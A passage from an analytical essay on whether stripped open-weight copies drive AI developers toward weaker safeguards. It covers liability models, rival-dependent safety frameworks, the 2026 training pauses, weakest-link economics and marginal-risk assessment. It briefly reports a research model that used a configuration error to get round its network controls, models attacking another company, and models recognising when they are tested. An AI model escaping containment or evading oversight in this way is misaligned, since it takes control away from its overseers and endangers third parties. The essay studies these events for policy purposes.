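
This liability can lower the developer's best level of removable safety. With κ at 0.1 and *L* at 1, that level falls from 0.50 to 0.42. A user who leaves because of a refusal now adds to the developer's liability, so the developer has more reason to avoid refusing. When κ is zero, liability leaves the best level unchanged at 0.80. When κ is −0.1, liability raises it from 1.25 to about 1.38, because safety keeps users away from the copies.

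The same liability makes it more valuable to reduce λ₀, the share lost to copies whatever the developer does about removable safety. With κ at 0.1, a small reduction in λ₀ is worth 2.50 per unit without liability and 3.42 with it. Cutting λ₀ from 20% to 15% would therefore be worth about 0.13 without liability and 0.17 with it. Making a model harder to distil could reduce λ₀, because weaker copies attract fewer users.

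Durable safeguards such as filtered training data may do less to reduce λ₀. Removing knowledge of pathogens from the copy won't win back a hobbyist who wants a cheap chatbot. But it makes the copy less dangerous, so the developer may owe less for each person who uses it. In the example, halving *L* from 1 to 0.5 would be worth about 0.12 to the developer, nearly as much as the cut in λ₀ was worth without liability. Liability can therefore favour durable safeguards over removable ones even when the durable ones win back no customers.

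*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also considers developer liability. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from downstream firms to the developer, nobody's safety spending changes, because the developer charges higher fees to compensate. It can't do this with stripped copies, whose users pay it nothing. Liability that adds to the total has two opposing effects in the model. It encourages spending to prevent accidents, but it also reduces profits when no amount of safety work could have prevented the harm. Refusals can't prevent harm from copies that no longer have them, so making the developer pay for that harm reduces its profits without encouraging prevention, unless it can turn to durable measures.

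The calculation charges the developer for every user who leaves, but some would switch to a rival's permissive model that is unrelated to the developer's. A court would have to distinguish these users from those who switch to models derived from the developer's, which could be difficult for distilled models. Charging for both groups would penalise the developer for competition it did not create and give it even more reason to stop refusing requests.

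### From a lower return to a race

The calculation represents all removable safeguards as a single quantity, with users responding the same way to each unit. But the first unit might be a refusal to help with nerve agents, which almost no customer minds, and the last a refusal to discuss medication with a psychiatrist. A developer under pressure could drop the medication refusal and keep the one on nerve agents. The profit formula also omits harm to people who never used the model, so the level of 1, which is the most profitable without copies, may still be too low for the public.

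The developer's margin is also fixed, but judging by Xu and colleagues' model, a developer would change its price as well. A price cut that halved the margin from 2 to 1 would raise the best level of safety in the third row from 0.50 to 0.58, because the developer would lose less profit with each departing user. Lower profits could still hurt safety in ways the formula omits, for instance if the developer had to lay off its researchers.

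The most important omission is a second developer, without which there can be no race. A rival could weaken its own safeguards and become more attractive to users who dislike refusals, putting pressure on the first developer. If that raised κ for the first developer from 0.1 to 0.2, its best level of safety would fall from 0.50 to 0.29. If the first developer then cut its safety, κ might rise for the rival.

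Stripped copies could also slow such a race. If the users who most dislike refusals have already moved to free copies, a rival that refuses slightly less has few of them left to attract. The rival's change would then barely affect κ for the first developer, which would have little reason to reduce its own refusals.

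## Whether developers have cut safety in response

Premise 4 is that developers spend less on safety when the return on it falls. But a developer that loses customers over its safeguards has other options, most of which keep or strengthen the safeguards.

| Response | Part of the race? | Sign of it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spend less on safeguards | Yes | A disputed report that OpenAI disbanded a safety team |
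| Loosen refusals | Yes | No clear case with copies as the cause |
| Stop releasing weights | No | Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private |
| Restrict access | No | OpenAI reserved its leading model's full hacking ability for a small group of testers |
| Move safeguards to its own servers | No | OpenAI now monitors its most capable models as they run |
| Invest in durable safeguards | No | OpenAI lists filtered training data among its possible safeguards |
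| Seek regulation | No | OpenAI has called for shared safety standards |

Only the first two responses count as the race that the argument predicts, and only if they weaken a safeguard that protects someone. A developer that stops its model from refusing light-hearted jokes, for example, makes no one less safe. Developers can also combine responses, such as by relaxing refusals for approved security firms and tightening them for everyone else.

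### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary rules about what the company must do before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Some set out how the company may respond if its rivals are less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. But if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must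 also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions let OpenAI lower its safeguards toward a careless rival's level, but not below it. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to just above 3. If the rival had the same clause, it could not respond by lowering its own safeguards, because they would already be worse than OpenAI's.

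That limit offers little protection when the rival's model is open-weight. Once people have removed the model's safeguards, its effective score may be close to 0 whatever its developer intended. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as dangerous capabilities spread, because OpenAI's safeguards then prevent less of the harm. OpenAI would still have to acknowledge the change, and it is not known to have announced one.

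A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards is not a frontier developer and would not trigger the clause. But OpenAI's safety advisers must also consider the "baseline risk" from other organisations' deployments when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. A host that sells access to a very capable model with its safeguards removed could add to that baseline risk.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism of another change in the same update, which made it voluntary to test a model's ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to its usage rules and guidelines for model behaviour. This narrowed the framework, though nothing suggests that copies prompted it.

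The 2025 version still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August the company announced a rewrite, saying that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. The timing of the rewrite is somewhat suspicious because OpenAI announced it just as a model seemed to be reaching the Critical level. At that level, the 2025 text requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the new version drops that requirement, the change will be better evidence of falling standards than a clause about rivals that OpenAI has not used.

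In February 2026, before any rival had given it cause, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, explains the change as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Its explanation closely fits Askell and colleagues' account of the problem, in which a company's expectations about its rivals are enough to make it less careful.

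The policy now has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps the lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if it has to.
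- If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that AI has begun to double the pace of its own progress.

All three commitments can only raise Anthropic's standards. But both promises to delay would no longer apply if even one careless competitor were close behind, because Anthropic would have no lead and its competitors would not all be careful. Distillation makes this more likely by helping such a competitor catch up. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not commit to it.

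Outside readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any existing protection. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. Both seem right, because the policy still promises to maintain or improve the current safeguards against helping novices make chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic dropped a set of promises about future models. One of these concerned RAND Security Level 4, a demanding security standard that GovAI notes is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. The standard is relevant to copies because someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove the safeguards from them, as with any other weights.

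Google DeepMind's condition was the broadest of the three. Under version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The condition had no specific trigger and required no public notice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. The analysis in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the new version better overall, partly because of a stricter security standard, but found that it still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Outsiders might therefore not notice if the company used such a condition.

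Many of the developers that customers could switch to have made no comparable promises. METR, which tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Meta and Nvidia, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu. The list predates Anthropic's February rewrite, so some of the missing companies may have published policies since. Still, it suggests that the rivals most likely to trigger OpenAI's clause have published the least about their safeguards.

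### The pauses of 2026

The leading developers slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. If competition were steadily reducing safety, they would be expected to have avoided anything that slowed them.

| Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some frontier training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face in July | To make its training systems more secure |
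| OpenAI | Slowed work on GPT-6 Astra from 7 August | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Held its largest training run until 28 August | To meet new safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in September | A model in training had got round its network controls |
| OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |
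| Anthropic | Delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks | Unrelated to any safety incident, according to the company |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The September stop followed the discovery that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The length of the Anthropic delay comes from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

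None of the pauses was a general halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls during its first slowdown, and in the autumn it released other models in the 6.1 series while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, two weeks is a significant delay when rivals are months apart or less. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

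The pauses are evidence against a general collapse in safety spending, but weaker evidence against premise 4. They were mostly about containment, meaning measures that stop a model from breaking out of the systems in which its developer trains and tests it. For example, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. Copies stripped of their safeguards do little to reduce the value of this work. When a model breaks out and attacks another company, its developer has to deal with the consequences, even if every hobbyist has moved to a free copy. A developer could therefore spend far more on containment while quietly loosening its refusals to keep customers.

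The restrictions on Astra's hacking ability are a closer test because permissive models compete in security. Hugging Face had already turned to GLM 5.2 because commercial models refused its requests. Under premise 4, OpenAI should have responded by making Astra more willing to help with security work, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. By OpenAI's own assessment, Astra also resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

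In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicts that advanced hacking ability will soon spread beyond a few American laboratories, and argues that trusted people across society should have access to defensive tools. This is the closest of OpenAI's published positions to premise 4, because OpenAI gives the spread of capability as a reason for wider access. But it proposes to widen access for trusted users, which could win back customers like Hugging Face without giving anonymous users anything new.

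A general loosening of refusals would probably show up in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for how its models should behave. The company rewrote the guidelines in October, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that it organised them around five values. One is minimising harm, and another requires models to work out what people intend instead of following instructions literally. Neither suggests looser refusals. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so it is better evidence of the company's aims than of how often its models refuse.

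### Spending and staff

Few figures on safety budgets are public, but OpenAI has disclosed how much computing one safeguard requires. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A training run with this monitoring needs about 20% more computing. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever Astra uses software tools.

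The extra 20% is a safety tax. In the economic models, developers with close rivals are tempted to cut safety when this tax is substantial. OpenAI instead made the monitoring compulsory, but only after one of its models had attacked another company. OpenAI was spending too little on monitoring before July, and nobody had been monitoring that model. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blames this on underestimating what the model could do, not on the cost. The decision shows that a serious incident can outweigh competitive pressure, but it gives little evidence of what OpenAI would do without one.

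There is less evidence about staff. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. Even a confirmed reorganisation would be hard to interpret, since the same people might be doing the same work in another department. The share of a company's employees and computing devoted to safety, measured the same way for several years, would be much more informative.

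Independent reviews do not fill this gap. GovAI and the other reviewers assessed what companies had promised, and METR's list records which companies have a safety policy. A company could keep an excellent policy while halving the staff who carry it out. For developers that release weights, even basic information is often missing, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek.

### Asking for rules

A developer that wants to keep its safeguards but fears losing customers has a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described such an appeal in September. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further by proposing shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

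Under the proposal, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI presented this as a way to keep careful companies from suffering a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI gave its own pause as an example, writing that the pause had hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. These conditions create a collective action problem, but OpenAI still paused.

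The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, and capability would be difficult to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. This also affects the clauses about rivals, because OpenAI can hardly confirm rigorously that a competitor has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards if the companies cannot reliably compare their models.

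Appeals for regulation can also be self-serving. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants discussions of international standards to cover both open and closed models. Such standards could restrict dangerous copies, but they could also burden low-cost competitors that have done nothing wrong. Whatever its motive, a developer that asks for a common minimum is not lowering its own standard, so the request counts against premise 4.

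### Telling the causes apart

Even a clear reduction in safety would confirm premise 4 only if stripped copies had caused it. Rivalry among the leading laboratories, political pressure or customers' complaints about refusals could also cause one. Several of these pressures coincided in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, and disagreed with the Pentagon about Claude's usage rules. In explaining why it dropped the pledge, Anthropic mentioned competing developers but not copies taking its customers. Rivalry is therefore the most likely cause, though the company's public explanation may be incomplete.

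The events of July 2026 don't settle the question either. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face only days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the kind of cheap, capable open-weight model that should have put pressure on American developers to loosen their safeguards. Because the two events were so close together, their effects on OpenAI are hard to separate. OpenAI tightened its controls that summer, so the attack evidently mattered more, but OpenAI might have tightened them further if K3 had not been released.

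Companies also relax rules for ordinary internal reasons. Anthropic's record of its policy changes contains several examples. In October 2024 it stopped requiring protection against distillation attacks for its less capable models, because it judged them not yet dangerous. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill, from the threats that its stricter security standard had to withstand. In July 2026 it reduced the number of employees entitled to see completely unredacted risk reports, partly because the company was growing. None of these changes would win back a customer who disliked refusals, so counting every relaxed rule as a step in a race would overstate the effect of competition.

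The possible causes predict different patterns, although they overlap.

| Cause | When safety would loosen | What would loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry among leading developers | Around the release of a rival's stronger model | Slow work that customers never see, such as testing before release |
| Politics | After an election, an order or a threat to a contract | Rules on uses that matter to the government |
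| Customers' complaints | As complaints build up, with or without a competitor | Mostly refusals of harmless requests |
| Stripped copies | Soon after a capable copy becomes easy to obtain | Refusals in fields where copies compete, such as security and biology |

A researcher could test for the last pattern by sending the same dangerous requests to successive versions of several models. A careful model should refuse all of these requests, so that removing mistaken refusals would not affect the results. In the invented example below, somebody has released a close copy of developer A's model but not of developer B's. Copies compete for security work but hardly for hospitals' medical work.

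| | Security requests refused before | After | Medical requests refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| Developer B | 90% | 86% | 90% | 87% |

Developer A's refusals fell by 10 percentage points in security and 3 in medicine, a difference of 7. Developer B's fell by 4 and 3, a difference of 1. If A had become less careful in general, its medical refusals would have fallen as much as its security refusals, and an industry-wide change in attitudes to security work would also appear in B's figures. Subtracting B's difference from A's leaves 6 points that neither explanation accounts for, which makes the copy the most likely cause. A real study would need many more models and would have to check that nothing else, such as a new government contract, had affected A's security business at the same time.

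This comparison would still not distinguish the effect of a stripped copy from that of an ordinary cheap rival. Timing helps little, because people can strip an open-weight model within hours of its release. Differences in strictness between open-weight models are more useful. A biologist who wants fewer refusals can use DeepSeek V3.2 as released, but would want a stripped copy of the much stricter Kimi K2.6. If closed developers loosened their biology refusals after the release of models like DeepSeek V3.2, ordinary competition would be enough to explain it. Premise 4 would have much stronger support if they did so only when stripped copies of models like Kimi K2.6 became popular.

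Companies' internal records would be more direct evidence, particularly if they show why customers cancelled and whether anyone cited those cancellations when proposing to relax a safeguard. OpenAI's clause about rivals could also produce public evidence, because the company would have to announce any change it made under the clause and share information to show that its safeguards were still better than the other developer's. Researchers could then check whether the rival's model was a copy, whether anyone had removed its safeguards, and whether OpenAI had relaxed its own safeguards only in the field where the two models competed.

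## Whether the least safe copy sets the level of safety for everyone

Premise 5 is that the public is less safe when developers spend less on safety. Whether this is true depends on what else people can use, though it seems almost true by definition. Strengthening or weakening a careful company's refusals may make no difference to someone planning a cyberattack, who can get the same answers from a copy with its safeguards removed. If everyone's safety depended only on the least safe copy in circulation, premise 5 would be false, because the safeguards that developers were cutting would already have stopped protecting anyone.

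### How separate efforts combine

Public safety is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed to it. Economists usually assume that the total amount of a public good is the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, while under a best-shot rule the largest one does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to the security of computer systems and illustrated them with the walls of a city.

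| Rule | The city's defences | Result if three people contribute 3, 5 and 8 | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | One wall, whose strength depends on everyone's total effort | 16 | Mistakes in everyday use |
| Weakest link | One wall of uneven height, which fails at its lowest point | 3 | Fraud by someone who picks the least restricted model |
| Best shot | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | 8 | Finding and fixing a flaw in software that everyone uses |

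Hirshleifer found that people come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, than of a good where contributions add up. Nobody can leave the work to others, since anyone who does less lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed that people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

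This encouraging result requires every contributor to want safety. In Varian's model, each person matches the other's effort up to the most they would choose to provide, so the person who gains least from safety, relative to its cost, limits the level for both. Someone who uploads a stripped copy may gain nothing from safety and so put no effort into it. If the developer cared only about weakest-link harms, its best response would be to make no effort either, because any extra effort would be wasted. The developer would be cutting safety in response to someone else's cut, as in a race to the bottom, but the uploader would not regret the outcome, and the developer's cut would do the public no further harm.

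Adding deployers makes a weakest-link system less reliable, even if the new ones are no worse on average. Suppose each deployer has an independent 5% chance of being careless. With 20 deployers, the chance that at least one is careless is 64%.

### An example with three deployers

Suppose three deployers serve the whole market, and a deployer's "safety" is the share of dangerous situations in which its safeguards prevent harm. Deployers A and B both have a safety of 0.9, and they account for 70% and 28% of all use, respectively. Deployer C sells access to a stripped copy with a safety of 0.2 and has the remaining 2%.

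A determined attacker compares all three and picks C, so the relevant level is 0.2. Accidents in ordinary use, such as a chatbot giving a nurse the wrong dose, happen wherever people are already using AI. They follow the average, weighted by use:

0.70 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.886

| | Now | A and B improve to 0.95 | A and B fall to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety | 0.886 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
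| Accidents per 1,000 dangerous situations | 114 | 65 | 212 |
| Safety of the attacker's choice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The improvement prevents 43% of accidents but does not hinder the attacker. If A and B instead cut safety to 0.8, accidents rise by 86% and the attacker is no better off. If C closed and its users moved to A and B, average safety would rise only from 0.886 to 0.9, but the safety of the attacker's best option would rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

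Many people who misuse AI are less determined than this. Suppose that of 100 would-be fraudsters, 60 try the deployer they already use, and are spread across deployers in the same proportions as everyone else, while the other 40 look for the least safe deployer. At present, about 7 of the 60 and 32 of the 40 get the help they want. If A and B improve to 0.95, about 4 of the 60 and the same 32 of the 40 get it, so the total falls from 39 to 36.

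The share of users who look for a less safe model probably varies with the harm. Many users in Kireyev's logs kept pressing the same chatbot after a refusal, but people who make sexual images of children search more carefully. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper cited a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against such material, that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where there is little moderation.

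### Which harms a developer can still reduce

An attacker wants the most helpful model, which may not be the one with the fewest safeguards. The leading closed models are probably several months ahead of open ones in hacking, so their safeguards can keep those extra abilities from attackers for about that long. Defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws.

Attackers also need to be able to run the copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models are expensive to run, so the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups. A small copy with its safeguards removed is therefore a weak link that almost anyone can exploit, while using a very large one requires the right hardware or a willing host.

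| Harm | What it mainly depends on | Do a developer's safeguards still reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in ordinary use | Average safety, weighted by use | Yes, roughly in proportion to the developer's share of use |
| Casual misuse | The model a person already has | Yes, unless the person looks elsewhere |
| Determined misuse that stripped copies can support | The least safe copy able to do the job | Hardly, unless the safeguards last in copies |
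| Determined misuse beyond the copies' ability | Safeguards on the leading models | Yes, until copies catch up |
| A model escaping from its developer's systems | That developer's containment | Yes |

Copies of a released model have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI. Tse and colleagues leave that risk out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

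Premise 5 therefore holds for most of these harms. It fails mainly when a developer drops a refusal that capable stripped copies have already made pointless, and even then casual users may get help they would not have looked for elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models also have some influence over how safe the least safe copy is. If C's stripped copy came from A's model, and A had left dangerous material out of the training data, C might have a safety of 0.5 instead of 0.2 through no effort of its own.

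### Marginal risk

A developer about to release a model may argue that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. To assess this argument, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, introduced a framework based on marginal risk. This is the harm a model adds beyond what other models and sources, such as web searches, already allow. The framework has six steps:

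1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stress that those six aren't necessarily wrong but don't establish that open models had increased the risk.

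The answer varied widely in their own analyses. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open model adapted to depict a particular person lets someone with no skill make them on a laptop.

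The finding about software flaws is now a poor guide. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. AI models have since broken into real companies, so the analysis needs to be repeated with current models.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The test covered practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting that could matter for weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. On that test, the release seemed to give attackers little that they could not already download. But the best models were also within five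 points of the estimated score of a human expert, so the total risk could be large even if the release added little to it.

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call comparing each open-weight release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the problem to a frog in water that slowly comes to the boil.

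Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and each new model adds 3%. Every release passes, yet the total risk rises by 34% after ten releases and doubles after 24. If the rule instead compared the total with the risk before the first release, it would block the second release, which would bring the increase to 6.1%.

Competing developers could raise the level of risk together, each citing the other's latest model as proof that its own adds little. Release standards would then fall even if no customer changed supplier. Copies stripped of their safeguards make this easier because new models can then be compared with a baseline that has none.

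A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If attackers already have an equally dangerous model, blocking another deprives legitimate users of it and may not prevent any attacks. Marginal risk is the right measure of what a single release causes, but somebody also has to check the total risk from all releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers compare new models with existing ones and periodically review whether cumulative trends should lower the threshold for release. Their support for this review is notable because Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, helped write the framework. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps don't weigh a model's benefits or account for threats nobody has thought of.

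### The case for open weights

In July 2026 the White House was considering action against Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on 24 July by 25 companies and organisations, urged the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) has an expanded list of more than 200 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

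The signatories accept that developers can't control model weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue, for three main reasons, that openness may be one of the most important ways to make AI safe.

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model closely, whereas a closed one may fail in ways that only its developer can see. FAR.AI's researchers, for example, needed the weights to measure the safety gap. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models retire old ones, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments on them.

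Defenders also need models as capable as those the attackers use. Hugging Face, one of the original signatories, learned this during its own investigation that month. Weakest-link reasoning strengthens this argument, because if criminals already have a copy with the safeguards removed, a refusal that also stops a security team protects almost nobody and leaves the team worse equipped.

The signatories also worry that a few closed models would become single points of failure. If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on one provider, a breach or fault could affect them all. Open models let organisations run different systems on their own machines. However, Tse and colleagues note that many products can depend on the same open model and inherit the same flaw, which stays in each product until its deployer installs a corrected version.

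### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do little about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

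He disagreed with the claims about safety because developers cannot withdraw the weights if they later discover a danger. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Biology worried him most, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

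To address misuse, he proposed mandatory safety testing for all models above a certain level of capability, open or closed. The tests would show whether open models are more dangerous and whether their developers can reduce the danger. He conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and several other signatories host such models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show which side is right.

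### The facts in dispute

The main dispute is over whether capable models help attackers or defenders more. Another part of Varian's model makes this question more precise. A defender pays *c* for each unit of effort and values a working system at *v*, while an attacker pays *d* and values breaking it at *w*. If *c*/*v* is lower than *d*/*w*, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter the attacker. If *c*/*v* is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

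Suppose *c* and *d* are both 1, *v* is 10 and *w* is 5. The defender's ratio is 0.1 and the attacker's is 0.2, so the attacker gives up. If a stripped copy cuts the attacker's cost to 0.4, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.08 and the attacker attacks. If the same model also cuts the defender's cost to 0.7, the defender's ratio falls to 0.07 and the attacker gives up again. Release can therefore make people safer or less safe, depending on how much it cuts each side's costs.

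The answer may differ between software and biology. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the update to every customer, though attackers still need only one unfixed flaw. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for flaws, helped stop a real attack in 2025. In biology, Raman and colleagues note that physical defences are often slower and more expensive than software fixes. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The evidence is thin, but it supports Amodei's worry about biology better than it would support the same worry about software.

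The two sides also disagree about whether outside scrutiny makes open models safer in practice. Researchers do find flaws, but a discovery protects people only if deployers adopt the fix, and it may also show attackers where to look. A useful study would track a sample of reported flaws and record how many copies in use received a fix, and how soon.

It is also uncertain how well the safeguards on closed models stop attackers. If people can regularly get around them, releasing the weights of a similar model adds less risk than it seems to. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

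Amodei expects testing to answer such questions. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but their letter doesn't say whether they would accept it as a condition of release. Because refusals can hide a model's abilities, Tse and colleagues recommend that testers first try to remove the safeguards and draw out the model's most dangerous abilities, as a well-resourced attacker would. They also warn that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

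Even a good test of one model measures only what an attacker could gain from it. To compare attack with defence, researchers could give the same unrestricted model to teams attacking and defending a simulated computer network, then repeat the exercise without the model. Nobody can safely do the same with a pandemic virus, so regulators will have to base their decisions about biology on indirect evidence.

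## Technical measures: safeguards that last and models that are harder to copy

A developer can counter stripped copies by building durable safeguards or by making the model harder to copy. Once the developer has published the weights, only durable safeguards help, but a closed model can benefit from both.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A much shorter stage of safety training then teaches it to refuse some requests but leaves the knowledge in place. Someone can therefore recover that knowledge by reversing only this last, shallow change. If the developer removes dangerous texts before pretraining, the model has no such knowledge to recover, and a downstream actor has to find suitable texts and teach it the subject.

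O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured how much protection this gives. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text, and the others got text without biology material that could help someone make a weapon. To find that material, the researchers listed telltale terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents were not flagged. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, and running it took less than 1% of the computing used for training. For most of the training text, however, the researchers cautiously removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

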